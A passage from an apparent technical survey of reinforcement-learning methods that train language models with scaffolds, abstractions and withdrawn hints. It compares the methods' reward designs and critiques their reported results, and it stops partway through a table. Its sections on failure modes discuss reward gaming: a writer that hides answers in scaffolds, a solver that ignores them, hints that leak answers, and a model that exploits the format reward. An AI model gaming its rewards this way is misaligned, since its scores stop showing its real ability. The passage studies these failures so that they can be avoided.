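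The solver, Qwen3-1.7B, had no warm start because it could already use a good abstraction. In an earlier version of the paper, *Learning to Discover Abstractions for LLM Reasoning*, detailed abstractions from o4-mini raised accuracy on GSM8K by about 8% in relative terms for Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but lowered it by about 5% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. Abstractions from an untrained Qwen3-4B hardly helped any of the three, so the benefit depends on both the model that writes the abstraction and the model that uses it.

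### Three failures and their remedies

Qu and colleagues foresaw three ways these rewards could go wrong. The writer might solve the problem itself and put the answer in the scaffold, which would get a high reward despite being useless as a scaffold. The solver might be so strong that it always succeeds, or so weak that it never does. Every scaffold would then get the same reward, and the writer would learn nothing. Or the solver might learn to ignore the scaffold, because getting better at solving problems without help also raises its reward.

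To prevent leakage, they told the scaffold-writing model not to reveal the solution and had another language model check each scaffold for the answer. They also tested the warm-start abstractions by giving a model the abstraction without the question, and it never produced the right answer in 16 attempts.

That test takes little compute and catches a scaffold that states the answer, but it can miss one that leaves the solver almost nothing to do. For the earlier counting question, suppose the scaffold is "53 of the numbers are divisible by neither 3 nor 5, so subtract 53 from the total." The total appears only in the question, so a model that sees only the scaffold would have to guess it, but the solver only has to do one subtraction. RLAD's writer moved some way in this direction. After training, more of its abstractions were what Qu and colleagues call "blind-follow" procedures, which the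 solver can carry out step by step without further insight. Such procedures shift work from the solver to the writer, but they aren't leakage and may be exactly what a small solver needs.

No specific remedy exists for a solver that always or never succeeds, but sorting the problems by difficulty helps. Qu and colleagues trained the solver on easy problems first, then on medium ones, and kept the hard ones for testing.

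To stop the solver from ignoring scaffolds, they mixed in prompts that had none and set the reward for those prompts to zero:

$$R_{\text{solver}}(x,z,y)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if there is no scaffold}\\ \mathrm{Acc}(x,y) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

On a prompt without a scaffold, every rollout now gets zero reward, so only the KL penalty acts, pulling the solver back towards the reference model. On a prompt with a scaffold, the solver can still get a reward. Improvements that appear on both kinds of prompt are therefore penalized when the scaffold is absent, but improvements that depend on the scaffold are not. RLAD otherwise follows DAPO's recipe, but it restores the KL penalty with β = 0.001. With β left at a library's default of zero, the extra prompts would have no effect.

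However, the trick only distinguishes prompts with a scaffold from prompts without one. A solver could satisfy it by reasoning better whenever a scaffold is present, regardless of what the scaffold contains.

Qu and colleagues tested these choices on AIME 2025, with accuracy averaged over four scaffolds per problem.

| Prompts without scaffolds | Easy problems first | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
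| Included, with the normal reward | No | 36.51 |
| Left out | No | 37.08 |
| Included, with zero reward | No | 37.50 |
| Included, with zero reward | Yes | 42.45 |

Zeroing the reward added about one point compared with leaving it on, and the whole device added 0.4 points compared with leaving those prompts out. Both gains are smaller than the 3.3 points that one problem is worth on a year's 30-problem AIME, so they don't support the paper's claim that the device is "critical for performance". The earlier version describes the benefit of including the prompts as minor. Nearly all of the improvement came from starting with easy problems, which added five points.

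### RLAD's results

The table shows the accuracy (%) of Qwen3-1.7B as the solver before training, after DAPO on the same problems without scaffolds, and after RLAD. DeepScaleR Hard is a set of problems that a much larger model solves at most 10% of the time.

| | AIME 2025, no scaffold | AIME 2025, scaffold | DeepScaleR Hard, no scaffold | DeepScaleR Hard, scaffold | AMC 2023, no scaffold | AMC 2023, scaffold |
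|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.75 | 36.25 | 20.21 | 22.14 | 86.41 | 78.01 |
| DAPO | 37.92 | 34.90 | 21.67 | 21.88 | 86.41 | 81.99 |
| RLAD | 38.04 | 42.45 | 23.54 | 24.84 | 87.25 | 88.35 |

Before training, scaffolds helped a little on the two harder sets but lowered the solver's score by 8.4 points on AMC 2023. The solver could already solve most of the AMC problems, so scaffolds could help on only a few and could distract it on many. Ordinary training with DAPO didn't teach the solver to use scaffolds. On AIME 2025, the uplift from scaffolds fell from +2.5 points to −3.0 after DAPO. After RLAD, uplift was positive on all three sets, at 4.4, 1.3 and 1.1 points.

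A fair comparison uses each model's best setting, which for DAPO on AIME 2025 is without a scaffold. On that basis, RLAD leads by 4.5 points on AIME 2025, 3.0 on DeepScaleR Hard and 1.9 on AMC 2023. But unless the DAPO baseline had the same easy-first schedule as RLAD, the lead could come mainly from the order of the problems. Without that schedule, RLAD's solver averaged only 37.50% on AIME 2025 with scaffolds, slightly below DAPO's 37.92% without them.

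The paper's introduction claims a much larger average improvement over DAPO on AIME 2025, 44%. No two scores in the results give that figure. RLAD's 42.45% is 12% higher, in relative terms, than DAPO's score without scaffolds and 22% higher than DAPO's score with them. With the best of four scaffolds for each problem, RLAD reaches 48.33%, which is 38% above DAPO's average with scaffolds and 43% above the untrained model's score without them. The project's web page, *Training LLMs to Discover Abstractions for Solving Reasoning Problems*, instead describes the 48.33% as the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts. Either way, choosing the best result requires the answer key. The abstract of the version of *RLAD* published in 2026 doesn't mention the 44%.

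Without scaffolds, the solver's accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from the untrained model's 33.75% to 38.04%, as high as with DAPO. This is puzzling because the zeroed reward and the KL penalty should have kept it near 33.75%. Evidently the penalty, with a weight of 0.001, was too weak to do so, and what the solver learned with scaffolds carried over to prompts without them. Qu and colleagues also find the result intriguing and leave the explanation to future work.

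Did the solver follow the scaffolds? In the earlier version, o4-mini compared solutions with abstractions and judged that 43% of solutions adhered to the abstraction the solver had read. But 39% also adhered when the solver had never seen it. With about 200 pairs in the test, a gap that small could easily be chance. (A good abstraction often describes what a competent solver would do anyway, so a high rate without it isn't surprising.)

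There is better evidence that the writer's abstractions are useful. When Qu and colleagues gave them to o4-mini, a much stronger solver that hadn't trained with the writer, its accuracy on mathematics questions rose from 80.4% to 85.8%. The trained solver also produced more varied solutions when given different abstractions. On AIME 2025, generating 16 solutions for each of 16 abstractions produced at least one right answer for 71% of the problems, compared with 65% for 256 solutions from the DAPO model without abstractions.

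### How the writer learned

Although the paper describes joint reinforcement learning, only the solver learned from fresh rollouts. The solver has to write several long solutions to score one scaffold, and Qu and colleagues didn't have the computing power to do this continuously, so they trained the writer on offline batches. The writer produced a batch of abstractions, the solver's results determined which were good, and the writer learned to imitate those. This method, rejection fine-tuning, is closer to another round of the warm start than to GRPO.

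With GRPO, rewarding the writer for the success rate has the same effect as rewarding it for the uplift. The solver's success rate without a scaffold is the same for every scaffold in a group, so it cancels out when GRPO subtracts the mean. With imitation, the choice matters. On an easy question, every scaffold may have a success rate of 1, including those that contributed nothing, and if the batch is filtered by success rate alone, the writer learns to imitate them all.

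Qu and colleagues also tried to train a single model to both propose abstractions and use them to solve problems. After light supervised training on questions paired with abstractions and solutions, they ran reinforcement learning, and the model very quickly lost the ability to propose abstractions. They suggest more extensive supervised training beforehand, or some intervention during reinforcement learning. The single-model methods in the previous section did keep their plans, but they had stronger support, such as PTA-GRPO's warm start on 10,000 problems and explicit reward for the right format. Qu and colleagues don't report what was missing from their setup, so their failure isn't evidence that one model can't do both jobs.

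### A frozen solver and a reward for uplift

TraceLift, a method from Han and colleagues, trains a writer model to produce reasoning for a frozen solver. The writer is a copy of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B or Qwen3-4B, and the solver is a model from the same family. The solver reads the reasoning along with the problem and produces a program or an answer, which a verifier checks. GRPO then updates the writer.

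The reward for a scaffold has three ingredients:

$$R=0.5\,V+0.5\,q\,u,\qquad u=\hat p-\hat p_0$$

- $V$ is the verifier's verdict on the solver's output, 1 or 0.
- $q$ is a quality score between 0 and 1 for the scaffold, from a separate reward model.
- $u$ is the estimated uplift. The solver attempts the problem three times with the scaffold and three times without it, and $\hat p$ and $\hat p_0$ are the two success rates.

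The quality model learned from 6,000 problems, half in mathematics and half in code. For each problem, Han and colleagues had a language model make flawed copies of a sound piece of reasoning, each with a particular kind of error, such as a missed edge case or an off-by-one error. A judge scored all the versions, and the quality model learned to predict the scores and to rank the sound version first. On held-out mathematics problems, it ranked the sound version above a flawed one 99% of the time. The errors in this test came from the same process as those in the training data, so the quality model may be less reliable on the writer's own mistakes.

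The verifier and the uplift estimate overlap more than the formula suggests. Let $p$ and $p_0$ be the solver's true success rates with and without the scaffold, so that $p=p_0+u$, where $u$ is now the true uplift. The expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=0.5\,p+0.5\,q\,u=0.5\,p_0+0.5\,(1+q)\,u$$

GRPO removes $p_0$ because it is the same for every scaffold in a group, which leaves uplift multiplied by $1+q$. If two scaffolds help equally, the better-written one gets a higher reward, but good writing adds nothing to the reward when a scaffold has no uplift.

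When uplift is negative, the quality score works the other way. Suppose the solver succeeds in two of three attempts without a scaffold.

| With the scaffold | Uplift | $V$ | Reward if $q=0.9$ | Reward if $q=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 succeed | +1/3 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 2 of 3 succeed | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 of 3 succeeds | −1/3 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.05 |

In the last row, the scaffold with the higher quality score earns 0.10 *less*. Han and colleagues regard this as a strength, since reasoning that looks good but misleads the solver deserves a larger penalty. That makes sense when a group also contains helpful scaffolds. But if all the scaffolds in a group do equal harm, they differ only in quality, and GRPO pushes the writer towards the worst-written one. This could happen especially on easy problems. If the solver always succeeds alone, uplift can't be positive, so a higher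 quality score can never raise a scaffold's reward.

Noise can cause the same reversal. If the solver succeeds half the time with or without a scaffold, three attempts with it and three without give a negative uplift estimate in about 34% of cases and a positive one equally often. These errors cancel on average, but they are large compared with the effect TraceLift is meant to detect. By Han and colleagues' bound, the estimate's standard deviation can be as high as 0.41, whereas the average uplift during training on code with Qwen2.5-7B rose from about 0.03 to 0.08.

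### What TraceLift added

The main comparison is with a writer trained on the verifier's verdict alone. The scores are average percentages over four code and four mathematics benchmarks. The frozen solver writes the final output.

| | Code, before training | Code, verifier only | Code, TraceLift | Maths, before training | Maths, verifier only | Maths, TraceLift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.49 | 52.28 | 54.89 | 46.51 | 64.72 | 69.23 |
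| Llama3.1-8B | 25.81 | 32.49 | 34.45 | 12.74 | 22.13 | 23.82 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.74 | 65.88 | 68.32 | 71.20 | 71.50 | 72.34 |

On code, TraceLift leads by 1.96 to 2.61 points. The solver never changed, so the gain must come from the scaffolds. They weren't longer; late in training, Qwen2.5-7B's scaffolds averaged 136 tokens with TraceLift and 166 with the verifier reward alone. In one task, the code must check that a string consists of lowercase letters, an underscore and more lowercase letters. The verifier-trained writer described a search pattern that could match only part of the string. TraceLift's writer added the two symbols that require the whole string to match.

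The mathematics results are weaker evidence about scaffolds because the writer often just solves the problem. TraceLift's quality score for code gives credit for not handing over the finished program, but its score for mathematics has no such criterion. For example, one scaffold includes the calculation 9801 + 99 + 1 = 9901, which gives the answer. When Han and colleagues had the trained Qwen2.5-7B writer answer the mathematics questions itself, it averaged 70.19%, slightly more than the 69.23% it achieved through the frozen solver. Training had made the writer better at mathematics, and the solver mostly had to copy its answers. This is the first of the failures that Qu and colleagues warned about, and a reward for uplift can't detect it.

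Han and colleagues also varied the reward on code with Qwen2.5-7B.

| Reward for the writer | Average on code (%) |
|---|---|
| Verifier only | 52.28 |
| Verifier plus quality, without uplift | 51.55 |
| Quality times uplift, without the verifier | 52.69 |
| Full reward, with an untrained judge for quality | 51.54 |
| Full reward, one attempt each way to estimate uplift | 53.75 |
| Full reward, three attempts each way | 54.89 |
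| Full reward, five attempts each way | 53.18 |

Adding a quality reward without an uplift reward did slightly worse than using the verifier alone. Without the uplift reward, the writer can be rewarded for reasoning that reads well but omits the detail the solver needs.

The untrained judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted with the same scoring guide that Han and colleagues had used to train the quality model. It gave a perfect score to 95.5% of 600 scaffolds. When $q$ is fixed at 1, the expected reward becomes $p-0.5\,p_0$, which ranks the scaffolds in a group exactly as the verifier does, so the judge added almost no information. This variant had the same extra solver attempts as the full method, so those attempts alone evidently don't explain TraceLift's gain.

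The control also gives a rough idea of how much results vary between runs. The judge variant and the verifier-only variant had nearly the same objective, yet they finished 0.7 points apart. TraceLift's lead of 2.6 points is larger than that, but it shrinks to 0.9 when uplift is estimated from five attempts each way, even though more attempts should make the estimate more accurate. Han and colleagues suggest that averaging over more attempts weakens useful contrasts between scaffolds. Chance is at least as plausible an explanation, especially since they compared these settings on the same benchmarks they used for the headline result.

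Han and colleagues describe the main scores as averages over three runs with different seeds. However, every code score corresponds to a whole number of solved problems, which would be very unlikely for averages over three separately trained models. The seeds probably varied only the evaluation, which should give nearly the same result each time because the models always choose their most likely token. The lead for Qwen2.5-7B amounts to 32 of 1,228 test items, and nobody knows how much of it a second training run would reproduce. The best evidence that the lead is real is that TraceLift beat the verifier-only reward on all four code benchmarks with all three models. It also kept a lead of 2.4 points when they trained all of Qwen2.5-7B's weights instead of a small set of added ones. However, training all the weights raised the verifier-only score by 5.6 points, more than TraceLift's reward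 added.

### A fixed target or a solver that adapts

With a frozen solver, a given scaffold has the same expected reward throughout training, so any improvement in the output comes from the writer's text. The writer's target is even more stable when the solver is a conventional program, which has no learned way of reading text that could change during training. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026), for example, a model writes a formal specification of a planning task, and the model's reward depends partly on whether a symbolic solver succeeds with that specification.

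The disadvantage is that a frozen solver can't learn to use the scaffolds it is given. If it handles them badly, as Qwen3-0.6B did with o4-mini's abstractions, the writer has to work around the weakness. The writer may also rely on quirks of that solver. TraceLift's main tests can't rule out such reliance because they always paired the writer with a solver from its own family.

A solver that is still being trained can adapt to scaffolds, and RLAD's results on AMC 2023 are consistent with that. Scaffolds lowered the untrained solver's score by 8.4 points and raised the trained solver's by 1.1. But each update to the solver can make a once-useful hint unnecessary, so scores from an offline batch go out of date. Alternating between training the scaffold writer and training the solver can also fail badly, as in *JoMoHa* (2026), where success on simulated household tasks rose from 83.0% to 90.5%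 and then fell to 31.5%.

Rewarding the writer for something other than the solver's success can keep the writer's target steadier while the solver learns. *SAGE* (2026) bases half of the planner's reward on a critic's rating of the plan and half on format. The solver reads the plan only if the rating is at least 0.3 out of 1, and otherwise answers directly. However, the planner loses no reward when a highly rated plan misleads the solver. TraceLift's ablation gives some reason for concern, since rewarding quality without regard to uplift did no better than ignoring quality.

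## Hints given during training and later withdrawn

A scaffold can also be temporary. When every rollout for a question fails, adding a hint to the prompt can produce some successes for GRPO to learn from. But the model must later work without hints, so success with them is useful only if it carries over to prompts without them.

How well training with hints carries over to problems without them depends partly on which prompt the update uses. When a model has written a correct solution after reading a question and a hint, training on the *hinted prompt* makes that solution more likely when the hint is present. This matches how the model wrote it, but the hint will be missing at test time. Training on the *bare prompt* makes the solution more likely given the question alone, as the test requires, but the model might almost never have written that text without the hint.

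### Scaf-GRPO: hints after repeated failure

In *Scaf-GRPO*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained the model on prompts that included the hints. They first had it attempt each mathematics problem eight times. They dropped the problems it always solved and kept half of those it sometimes solved and all of those it never solved. The unsolved problems made up about half of the final training set. They then used DeepSeek-R1 to write three kinds of hints for each problem from its reference solution: the knowledge required, a plan, and the steps of the solution itself, with four items of each kind.

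1. For the first 15% of training, the model gets no hints. Many early failures come from problems such as unfamiliar formatting, which the model soon overcomes alone.
2. After that, if all eight rollouts for a question fail, the model tries again with one knowledge item in the prompt, then with two, three and four.
3. If it still fails, it gets the plan items in the same way, and then the solution steps.
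4. The first correct solution replaces a random failed rollout. If all twelve hinted attempts fail, the group stays as it was and gives no signal.

With one success and seven failures, the advantage is +2.65 for the success and −0.38 for each failure. The update makes the successful solution more likely on the hinted prompt and the failed ones less likely on the bare prompt. It does not directly make a correct solution more likely on the bare prompt. Any improvement there has to come from generalisation, which is possible because the same weights handle both prompts.

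The search is meant to find the smallest hint that works, but each level gets only one attempt, so a success may be due to luck. If a model solves a question 5% of the time regardless of the hint, twelve attempts will include at least one success 46% of the time. Some of the method's benefit may come from these extra attempts, which plain GRPO doesn't get.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 27.5% accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks before training, 45.2% after training with GRPO and 50.9% after training with Scaf-GRPO. Three quarters of Scaf-GRPO's 5.7-point lead comes from ten more problems solved on three small benchmarks, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. On the four larger benchmarks, the lead ranges from 0.8 to 4.2 points. Scaf-GRPO also beat GRPO by 2.7 to 3.9 points on four other models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

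Zhang and colleagues also counted how often the model solved a problem without a hint after previously solving it only with one. In the first 300 steps, this happened 2,670 times with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, while plain GRPO turned 1,123 total failures into successes. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the counts were much closer, at 483 and 434.

Giving hints from the first step lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average to 46.2%. The team attributes the drop to the model depending on hints, though about four fifths of it comes from eight AIME problems. Any hint-free period between 10% and 40% of training gave an average of at least 49.5%.

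Training on the bare prompt gave 47.3%. In that version, GRPO's probability ratio divides a token's probability without the hint by its probability with the hint. If a hint raises the probability of a crucial token from 1% to 90%, the ratio starts at 0.011. The ratio multiplies the token's gradient, so the gradient for the step the model most needs to learn is about 1% of its usual size.

### RuscaRL: showing the rubric, then removing it

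In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained on the prompt alone. Their method, RuscaRL, is for open-ended tasks such as medical advice, where a rubric lists what a good response should contain. If the task is to introduce reinforcement learning, for example, a response might earn 6 points for explaining the agent, environment and reward, and lose 7 for confusing the environment with the reward. A grader model checks each item, and the training reward is the response's total points divided by the maximum.

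The same rubric items also serve as hints. In a group of $G$ rollouts, rollout $i$ sees this share of them:

$$\lambda_i(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\alpha(t-t_0)}}\cdot\frac{G-i}{G-1}$$

Here $t$ runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. The second factor gives the first rollout the most items and the last one none, which keeps the group varied. The first factor removes the hints over time, where $t_0$ sets when this happens and $\alpha$ sets how sharply. In the best setting, $t_0$ was 0.2 and $\alpha$ was 125, so this factor falls from 98% to 2% between about 17% and 23% of the way through training, which is closer to switching the hints off than to fading them. After that, training is ordinary GRPO with a rubric reward.

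On a 500-question sample of HealthBench, a medical benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 23.4 before training. It scored 52.0 after training with the rubric used only for the reward, and 56.4 when the rubric also supplied hints, so the hints account for 4.4 points of the 33-point gain. Showing the model the whole rubric throughout training gave a score of 36.8, which is 15.2 points lower than never showing it.

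The benefit varied between tasks. On another medical benchmark, LLMEval-Med, hints raised the score from 56.5 to 65.3, but on a creative-writing benchmark they made almost no difference. After a supervised warm start, hints added only 1.4 points on HealthBench, and with the base version of the model they lowered the score by 1.1. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the benefits of a warm start and hints overlap, since both help the model find good responses early on.

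### SCOPE-RL: sub-questions with hidden answers

A rubric item reveals part of the desired response. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, instead gave the model an ordered list of sub-questions and made the answers available only to the checker. For the earlier counting question, the sub-questions might be how many multiples there are of 3, of 5 and of 15, so the prompt would reveal the method but none of the numbers.

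The model first attempts each original question eight times. If fewer than half the attempts succeed, it starts again with a prompt that includes the sub-questions, and answers them all before the main question. With $m$ sub-questions, the reward is

$$R=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Pi_i+\frac{1}{2}\,\Pi_m\,\mathbf{1}[\text{main answer correct}]$$

where $\Pi_i$ is 1 if the first $i$ sub-answers are all correct and 0 otherwise. A rollout that finds 33 and 20 but miscounts the multiples of 15 earns 1/3. One that gets all three counts right and then slips in the final sum earns 1/2. Failed rollouts can therefore earn different rewards, and GRPO can learn from a group with no success at all. The rule is strict, however. A rollout that gets the first sub-answer wrong earns nothing, even if it ends with 47.

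SCOPE-RL also intervenes sooner than Scaf-GRPO. A question with three successes in eight rollouts gives GRPO a signal on the bare prompt, but SCOPE-RL discards those rollouts and trains on the version with sub-questions. As the model improves, more questions pass the 50% threshold, and SCOPE-RL removes their sub-questions. A second stage uses only the original questions, and a judge model scores the reasoning behind correct answers.

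The team trained Qwen3-8B on 2,400 problems from DAPO-Math and tested it on four mathematics and science benchmarks. Average accuracy was 40.5% before training, 55.8% with GRPO, 65.9% after the first stage, which uses sub-questions, and 66.4% after both stages. On problems from Big-Math, accuracy was 53.6% with GRPO, 62.4% after the first stage, and 64.8% after both. These leads over GRPO are larger than Scaf-GRPO's. But the first stage changes both what the model reads and how it earns partial credit, so the scores don't show how much the sub-questions would help with an ordinary outcome reward.

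### A hint writer that learns with the solver

Hints written before training can't be tailored to the mistakes a model makes later. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces HiLL, a method that trains a second model to write hints while the solver trains. When all eight of the solver's attempts at a question fail, the hint writer, which starts as Qwen3-4B-Instruct, reads the question, one failed attempt and the reference solution, and produces four hints. The solver makes eight attempts with each hint. The attempts with the best hint replace the failed group, and the solver trains on them with the hinted prompt. GRPO trains the hint writer by comparing all four hints.

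A hint $h$ for question $q$ earns

$$R(q,h)=\big(1-\hat p^{\,8}-(1-\hat p)^{8}\big)\cdot\exp\left(-\frac{\max(\hat\rho,0)}{T}\right)$$

where $\hat p$ is the solver's success rate with the hint. The first factor is the chance that a group of eight contains both successes and failures. The second penalises *hint reliance*, $\hat\rho$. To measure it, HiLL takes the solver's correct hinted solutions and compares their log-probability with and without the hint, averaged per token. The constant $T$ is 0.3. A hint that leaks the answer or a key calculation gets −0.2.

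Xia and colleagues justify the penalty with a bound. If $\rho$ is the reliance summed over a whole solution and averaged over correct solutions, then the success rate without the hint, $p$, and with it, $p_h$, satisfy

$$p\ \ge\ p_h\,e^{-\rho}$$

For example, if a solver succeeds half the time with a hint and $\rho$ is 2, it must succeed at least 6.8% of the time without the hint. But HiLL trains with the per-token average, which loses this guarantee. An average reliance of 0.02 over a 500-token solution gives a $\rho$ of 10, for which the bound guarantees a success rate of only about 1 in 44,000. HiLL's penalty would still leave that hint with 94% of its reward. The bound also applies only to the solver before the update, so it can't show what the solver will learn from the hinted solutions.

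The experiments are better evidence for the penalty. The table gives average accuracy (%) without hints on six mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem.

| Solver | GRPO | Scaf-GRPO | HiLL without the reliance penalty | HiLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 21.9 | 21.5 | 23.7 | 24.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 41.1 | 41.0 | 42.7 | 44.2 |

The penalty added 0.9 and 1.5 points. Without it, reliance rose steadily during training and the hints were longer. For a geometry question about the path of a moving point, the full method produced an 18-word suggestion to introduce a parameter and then eliminate it. Without the penalty, the writer produced a 108-word hint that set up the coordinates and specified which equations to write. The solver succeeded in one of eight attempts with the short hint and three of eight with the long one.

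Each HiLL training step took 3.8 times as long as a GRPO step with Llama and 2.6 times as long with Qwen, so part of HiLL's lead may come from the extra computation. Scaf-GRPO did no better than GRPO in this comparison. The training set covered a wide range of difficulty, whereas half the problems in Zhang and colleagues' set were ones the model never solved.

### One policy that writes and uses its hints

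In *Teach to Learn*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that training Qwen3-8B with several hints per failed question raised accuracy quickly at first, but accuracy later fell. The updates from hinted and unhinted attempts were often nearly perpendicular, so learning to solve questions with hints did little to improve performance without them. Updates also tended to concentrate on the hinted attempts, which the researchers call "hinted reward shift".

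In their method, HATCH, one policy writes the hints and solves the questions. After eight failures, it reads the reference solution, writes four hints and makes eight attempts with each. Training uses all 32 attempts, but multiplies their advantages by

$$\beta=\mathrm{clip}\left(\kappa s^{5},0,1\right),\qquad s=\frac{n_{\text{none}}}{n_{\text{none}}+n_{\text{mixed}}}$$

where $n_{\text{none}}$ is the share of unhinted groups with no success, $n_{\text{mixed}}$ is the share with both successes and failures, and $\kappa$ is a constant. HATCH smooths both shares over recent steps. If $\kappa$ is 1, the weight is 0.33 when $s$ is 0.8, and only 0.03 when $s$ is 0.5. RuscaRL's hints disappear on a fixed schedule, whereas HATCH's lose weight as the model begins to succeed alone.

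HATCH also trains the policy to write hints, rewarding it for how much they help. This can interfere with learning to solve questions, so HATCH removes any part of the hint-writing update that directly opposes the solving update.

The table gives Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on nine mathematics benchmarks, all without hints.

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO without hints | 47.58 |
| Offline hints, written in advance by Qwen3-8B | 48.07 |
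| External hints, written in advance by the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48.80 |
| Online hints from the current policy, which isn't trained to write them | 50.16 |
| Jointly learned hints, with conflicting updates left in | 51.93 |
| Jointly learned hints, full method | 53.76 |
| Full method, but with a constant weight on hinted attempts | 44.96 |
| Full method, but with a weight that falls linearly | 48.25 |

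Hints from the larger external writer improved on offline hints by only 0.7 points, while hints from the current policy improved on them by 2.1. Training the policy to write hints added another 1.8 points, as did removing conflicting updates. Fading the hints had the largest effect, since a model trained with a constant hint weight finished 8.8 points below the full method and 2.6 below plain GRPO, which uses no hints. The main scores are averages over three training runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.8 points.

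HATCH also beat GRPO by 3.6 points on Qwen3-1.7B and by 1.7 on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In the same experiments, HiLL reached 49.44% on Qwen3-8B.

### Leaked answers and imaginary hints

A solver can also succeed by copying the answer from its hint. Scaf-GRPO allows this at its last level, where DeepSeek-R1 breaks the entire reference solution into steps. In the example in the instructions, the final step gives the answer, a hypotenuse of 5 cm. RLAD's leakage check, which has a model answer from the hint without seeing the question, would catch this.

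HiLL penalises hints that leak the answer, but one of its published examples nearly does so. The question asks for the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid with parallel sides of 33 and 21 and other sides of 10 and 14. HiLL's hint writer described the result as "just above 25", and the correct length is exactly 25. The reliance penalty may do little to prevent this, because a leaked number mainly affects a few tokens and HiLL averages over the whole solution.

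Training can also teach a model to refer to hints it never received. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *ViCuR* for distillation, where a student model writes answers and a teacher scores each token. Their students, Qwen3-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-8B, answered questions about images. In the baseline, the teacher was the same model as the student but also read answer-based information under the label "Hint". Training pulled the student towards what the teacher would write, although the student never saw the hint. ViCuR instead gives the teacher a description of the relevant parts of the image, and the student can see the image too.

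The table shows how many of the student's 7,040 outputs per epoch (one pass through the training data) contained the word "Hint".

| Student | Teacher and its hint | Epoch 1 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Same model, answer-based | 107 | 3,021 | 4,054 |
| 2B | Same model, visual | 88 | 1,198 | 3,264 |
| 8B | Same model, answer-based | 38 | 2,447 | 3,743 |
| 8B | Same model, visual | 28 | 103 | 2,424 |
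| 8B | 32B model, none | 26 | 14 | 16 |
| 8B | 32B model, visual | 25 | 38 | 44 |

By the fifth epoch, more than half the outputs from the students with answer-based teachers mentioned a hint, and those outputs used the word about ten times each. Visual hints delayed these mentions more than they prevented them. But when a 32-billion-parameter teacher read visual hints, only 44 outputs mentioned one, so the label in the teacher's prompt can't fully explain the mentions. The 8-billion-parameter student with an answer-based teacher also became less accurate, averaging 58.2% over seven benchmarks, compared with 60.8% before training and 65.4% after GRPO without hints.

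The word count would not detect a student that had learned to depend on hints without mentioning them. The count also comes from distillation, but GRPO could likewise teach a model to mention absent hints when it trains on the bare prompt, as RuscaRL does. If a rollout refers to its rubric and earns a high reward, the update makes that reference more likely on a prompt with no rubric.

### Four explanations for a large gain

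Large gains from hints can also come from a flaw in the reward or the test. In *Hints, Critics, and Teachers*, Fu (2026) investigated this possibility after training Qwen2-VL-2B on 20,830 visual mathematics problems that it rarely solved. At the start, 85–97% of GRPO's groups contained no correct answer. Fu used the opening parts of reference solutions as hints, reducing the share of rollouts with hints from 95% to 5% over the first 300 steps and giving none in the last 200. On 800 held-out problems, the model trained with hints scored 51.4% and the one trained with plain GRPO scored 41.0%.

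Fu tested four possible explanations for the high scores. Fu rejected the explanation that the model had learned to guess common answers, because guessing could reach at most 8.7%, while 48.9% of the outputs in this check were correct. Fu also rejected the explanation that the model had exploited the reward for correct formatting, because the correct outputs contained genuine multi-step reasoning.

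The third explanation was partly right. Some test problems shared a template with training problems, which inflated the score by about 3 points. On the remaining problems, accuracy was still 45.9%, up from 3.5% before training.

Fu confirmed the fourth, which concerned an older test set of 319 problems. Most were multiple-choice questions with four options, on which every model scored close to chance. The hinted model got 21.3% on this set and plain GRPO got 27.6%, so the faulty measure hid the benefit of hints. Across the study's eleven training methods, those that scored higher on this set tended to score lower on DynaMath, a benchmark from outside the training data. Fu interprets this to mean that models did better on the old set if they kept guessing a letter, as the untrained model did.

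On DynaMath, the hinted model scored 31.2% and plain GRPO scored 27.5%. Fu trained each model only once and advises against ranking methods that differ by less than about 5 points. The 3.7-point gap on DynaMath is therefore too small to rank the two methods, though the 10.4-point lead on the held-out problems is large enough.

The benefit of hints also depends on how often the model fails without them. Fu found no significant advantage for hints in an earlier round on easier problems, where the share of GRPO's groups with no correct answer fell from 77% to about 30% during training. This dependence could also explain why Scaf-GRPO only matched GRPO on the mixed-difficulty problems in the comparison by Xia and colleagues.

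## What one score per response can teach about the plan

With or without hints, GRPO usually learns about a plan from a single number, the reward for the finished rollout. When a rollout fails, that number doesn't show whether the plan was bad or the model carried it out badly.

### Why every token gets the same advantage

Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO raise or lower each token's probability according to the reward that comes after it, minus a baseline. Mishra and colleagues derive GRPO from this rule in two steps. First, an outcome reward arrives only at the end, so the reward still to come is $R_i$ at every token of the plan and the answer. Second, GRPO's baseline is the group's mean reward, which it calculates once per group. GRPO subtracts this baseline from $R_i$ and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. None of these three numbers depends on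 the token's position $t$, so every token in the rollout gets the same advantage, $A_i$.

Without the clip, the KL penalty and the length weights, the update for one question is

$$g=\frac{1}{G}\sum_i A_i\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(i,t)$$

where $\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(i,t)$ is the direction in which to change the weights to raise that token's log-probability fastest.

Suppose four rollouts attempt the earlier counting question. Two use plan A, which adds the counts of multiples of 3 and of 5, then subtracts the count of multiples of 15. The other two use plan B, which omits the subtraction.

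| Rollout | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
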